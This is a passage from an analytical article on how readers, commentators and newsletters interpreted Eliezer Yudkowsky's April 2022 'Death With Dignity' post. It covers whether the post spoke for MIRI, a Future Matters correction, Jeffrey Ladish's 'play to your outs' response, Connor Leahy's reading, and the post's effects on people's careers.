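MIRI has also become more careful to distinguish its position from its staff's opinions. In 2025 it introduced the MIRI Single Author Series. MIRI explained in its *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* newsletter that authors in the series share their individual perspectives on topics relevant to its mission. Each piece carries a notice from MIRI that it does not "claim to speak for all of MIRI".

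Staff also distinguish their own views from their colleagues' in informal discussion. In the comments on the 2025 fundraiser, an employee answered a question about MIRI's track record with a personal opinion and distinguished it from the views of Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon. The employee thought the failed research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. The employee added that it was hard to draw general lessons from MIRI's history because different people had championed different projects and MIRI was "nearly a ship of Theseus", a reference to the puzzle about a ship that has had every plank replaced.

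MIRI has also labelled pieces that do state its position. In late 2026 it published an article by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, with a note under his name that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky had endorsed it "on behalf of MIRI". Yudkowsky's April 2022 post had neither an endorsement like this nor a disclaimer. The missing disclaimer means little, because the Single Author Series did not exist yet, but readers had to judge from the title and text whether he was speaking for the organisation.

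## How readers and commentators described the post

Some readers took the post as an announcement of MIRI's decision, others as Yudkowsky's own view, and a few as mostly a joke. In the post's comments, one person who read it as MIRI's decision asked, "completely seriously", what LessWrong's users could do to help "now that MIRI has changed to the Death With Dignity strategy". The reply came from someone who had been in tears over the post and wanted mental health guidance for people who struggle with the idea that humanity is doomed. Neither commenter mentioned any action by MIRI, and Yudkowsky had not described any.

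Another reader asked for a clear answer on whether this was MIRI's policy, because from the outside "a MIRI authority figure" seemed to be saying it was. That description was fair, since Yudkowsky had authority at MIRI and had put its name in the post's title. Someone else treated his views and MIRI's as the same, writing that they would believe whatever "he and MIRI" considered the most likely future.

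One commenter thought this reading might lead people to say that MIRI had given up but that DeepMind, OpenAI and the others were still trying. Half a dozen groups were working on alignment, and the commenter thought the post would have alarmed people more if MIRI had been the only one.

### The *Future Matters* correction

The best-documented misreport appeared in a mid-2022 issue of *Future Matters*, a monthly newsletter about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Its summary of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* mentioned the April post in passing, stating that he had "recently announced that MIRI had pretty much given up on solving AI alignment" and was now giving his reasons for thinking that humanity "is therefore doomed".

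A reader objected to a summary of the post, saying that Yudkowsky had not announced what it claimed, that the claim was false, and that the "therefore" made no sense. The reader cited Bensinger's comment. The summary's author replied that he had based his wording on the sentence "MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". He had not seen Bensinger's comment, and even after the reader pointed him to it, he was still unsure how much of the post to take literally. He added a note to the summary saying that, according to Bensinger, "MIRI has [not] decided to give up on reducing existential risk from AI."

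The sentence the author relied on doesn't support what he wrote. In it, Yudkowsky was admitting that MIRI had failed so far, which a research group can do without deciding to stop. The sentence also contains no announcement. The author's verb, "announced", matches the one in the title, which may have influenced him more than he realised.

His note corrected the most damaging misunderstanding, that MIRI had stopped trying to prevent a catastrophe, but it left in place the original claim that MIRI had given up on solving alignment. The two are compatible, because an organisation could give up on solving alignment and still try to reduce the risk by persuading governments to halt AI development. MIRI later moved a long way in that direction, when it put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research. The objecting reader's evidence did not quite refute the original claim either,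 because Bensinger had not addressed it in his list of possible meanings. The claim was still wrong about MIRI in mid-2022, because MIRI was supporting alignment research and its leaders were looking for better ideas, though with little hope of finding them.

Even with the note, the text still presents Yudkowsky as making an announcement on MIRI's behalf. When the author added the note, he split the original sentence in two but kept the "therefore", so humanity's doom still seems to follow from MIRI's decision. The Substack edition, by van der Merwe and Stafforini, repeats both the claim and the correction. Elsewhere in the issue, they treat the pessimism as Yudkowsky's own and say he had become "despondent and fatalistic" after years as one of the loudest advocates for AI safety.

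### Separating the title from the content

Hardly anyone thought the whole post was a joke. One reader complained that others were ignoring its April Fools' Day date and that Yudkowsky had meant to provoke people rather than make "an ironclad proposal". Another replied that this would be out of character, because misleading people to provoke them would damage the field's reputation, and Yudkowsky had warned in the same post against justifying such tactics by their results.

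A more common view was that only the post's presentation was a joke. Jeffrey Ladish wrote in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he had heard Yudkowsky say "basically all those things" on other days of the year. "Maybe 'MIRI announces' was a joke," he added, but he was pretty sure that most of the content was serious. By comparing the post with what Yudkowsky had said before, he reached nearly the same conclusion as Bensinger.

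Ladish, who himself works on the danger from AI, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival. But he objected to the mindset. He associated the phrase "death with dignity" with assisted dying, so it made him think of someone peaceful who had stopped fighting, which he found depressing.

Ladish's alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly and tries only to limit the damage will almost always lose anyway. The better approach is to work out which draws could still win the game (the player's "outs") and play as though one of them is coming, while knowing that a loss is more likely. Ladish thought people could keep their hope in the same way without losing sight of the odds. He said his strategy and Yudkowsky's were identical and only the connotations differed.

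The commenters who preferred the original wording mostly worried about what people would do with the new one. Card players know what is in their deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so people who play to the outs they can think of may wreck others they haven't noticed. A plan that does enormous damage is also much easier to devise than one that solves alignment, so a slogan could do net harm even if it misled very few people. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the attack still killed people.

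A commenter also argued for "dignity" on the grounds that people can perceive it when they can't perceive a change in the odds. Two plans may both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero, yet one is obviously saner and more careful. The commenter compared this to tidying a program's code when you don't know where the bugs are. Playing to outs makes more sense once somebody has found one, and Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any. He answered that people have to look for outs first, and he feared that Yudkowsky's framing would discourage them. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation.

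Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was counterproductive for Ladish himself, but not as confident that his own framing would suit people in general. One commenter wanted both framings at different times, because a period of mourning in October 2017 had been important to them but mourning was the wrong mood for getting through a day's work. These people were treating the slogan as a frame of mind. If they had thought it was MIRI's strategy, they would have had to ask what changing it would mean for MIRI's projects, and nobody in the discussion did.

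### Explanations of what the framing is for

A short explanation on LessWrong presents the post as a way around a weakness in human psychology. People who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, instead of whatever would help most. They could try to change their psychology, but that rarely works. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but beliefs are connected, so one comfortable falsehood will distort their other predictions. Or they could change the goal from survival to better log odds of survival, which they can improve even in a terrible position. On this account, Yudkowsky chose the last option because it distorts decisions less than false hope does.

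The explanation fits Yudkowsky's advice about emotions well. It goes too far if it means he had stopped caring about survival for its own sake, because he wrote that "My utility function isn't up for grabs" and that he would not pretend not to regret the planet's death. The explanation's author later offered a better comparison, to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath without convincing themselves that a miracle is coming.

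Connor Leahy, who ran a new alignment company called Conjecture, gave a similar reading in a July 2022 interview, but with more emphasis on preventing harm. He thought that most people are bad at choosing actions by their consequences, and that frightened people feel something must be done and settle on something drastic, such as blowing up the chipmaker TSMC. He took the post to mean that anyone who finds such a plan attractive should stop calculating and ask what would be dignified, and that they would then do more to save the world than if they tried to save it directly.

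Leahy also compared dignity points to reward shaping, a technique in which developers give an AI system partial credit during training for steps towards a goal it seldom reaches. People who see no value in a future where humanity loses get no credit until the very end. He found it healthier to value getting closer to success, and said that he expected to die but would have a great time trying.

Leahy called the underlying idea an "antimeme", an idea that people tend to forget or resist, and thought this was why Yudkowsky conveyed it so indirectly. Some readers of the interview were unimpressed, and one complained that Leahy kept mentioning antimemes without saying what they were, which made the claim impossible to test. Leahy's explanation is also generous, given how many readers the post confused.

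Leahy's reading is useful evidence about attribution, though. He ran a different organisation with its own research plans, but he could adopt the attitude himself, and spoke of "Eliezer, or people like me" as sharing it.

Some people heard resignation in the phrase even when it was carefully described. Another LessWrong user wrote that the "kidding not kidding" post seemed at first to recommend going out with some semblance of dignity, but that anyone who read to the end would see that Yudkowsky was proposing a way to think about long odds. The user then asked how humanity could die with more dignity. Several people suggested useful work, such as finding ways to pass what AI systems learn back to human experts. One proposed dropping survival as a priority, ending alignment research, which they considered hostile to future AI, and adapting human interests to the AI's.

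### What readers said the post did to them

Several people described effects on their mood or their career. These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common any reaction was. One commenter knew three people who had lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about the post. The same commenter thought it was unkind to blur sarcasm and sincerity when so many readers regarded Yudkowsky as an authority. Another commenter felt calmer and thanked him for being frank.

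A final-year computer science student at MIT wrote that they and two friends had been deciding what to specialise in. The student had been torn between AI and earning money to give away by working in distributed systems or cryptography. They said the post had "singlehandedly convinced two of us" not to work on AI or alignment, and their reasoning started from Yudkowsky's standing as an expert. Someone replied that many people in the field, including a plurality of those with meaningful AI experience, disagreed with his basic outlook and considered him wildly overconfident. A person could reject that outlook without rejecting the field, unless they thought Yudkowsky represented all of it.

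The title could lead readers to mistake Yudkowsky's view for MIRI's. The student went further and took it for the view of the whole field.

The post drew other people into alignment work. One said that the post, together with a report on another unsolved part of the problem, had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment", because they now realised that nobody knew what to do. Another had the same experience and decided to reorganise their life. A later commenter, who had occasionally talked with newcomers, said they would not be surprised if most people who entered the field in the following year did so mainly because of the post. A few conversations are thin evidence for such a big claim. But some of those newcomers had apparently said, "I thought the MIRI folks were on it or something", so they were partly motivated by the impression that MIRI no longer had the problem under control.

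### Later uses of the phrase

Later speakers and writers connected the phrase with Yudkowsky more than with MIRI. He used the idea again in March 2023, in an interview the day after his *TIME* article was published. He said he had assumed that a moratorium had no popular support, but that it would "lack dignity to not even try to say what ought to be done". In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, one participant warned that support for a tough treaty was no excuse for reckless schemes, and referred people to "the Death With Dignity FAQ". The participant was treating the post as a guide to ethics, which describes much of it well.

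In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the non-religious winter celebration Secular Solstice, Daniel Speyer introduced the passage on dignity as "something Eliezer posted on April first, 2022" and never mentioned MIRI. The speech is about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Speyer argued that if humanity's odds really are minuscule, motivating people with how wonderful the future could be is the same mistake as paying the mugger. He offered dignity as another source of motivation, but did not know how seriously to take the post or how far Yudkowsky endorsed it. He also softened the post's joke about doubling the chance of survival from 0% to 0% by changing both figures to "approximately 0%".

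Whether people mention MIRI depends a lot on how they refer to the post. People who give the full title repeat its statement that MIRI is announcing a strategy, whatever they think of that statement, but the short form "Death with Dignity" leaves the organisation out. Ladish attributed every claim he discussed to "Eliezer", but his first sentence also contains the words "MIRI announces" because he cited the post by its full title.

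A bare link to the post has the same effect, and it doesn't lead readers to Bensinger's explanation. One newcomer who searched for "AI Risk lesswrong" found the post before anything else on the site. The newcomer suspected that most people who followed a link to it would read only the title or the opening summary, which contains the ambiguous "we".
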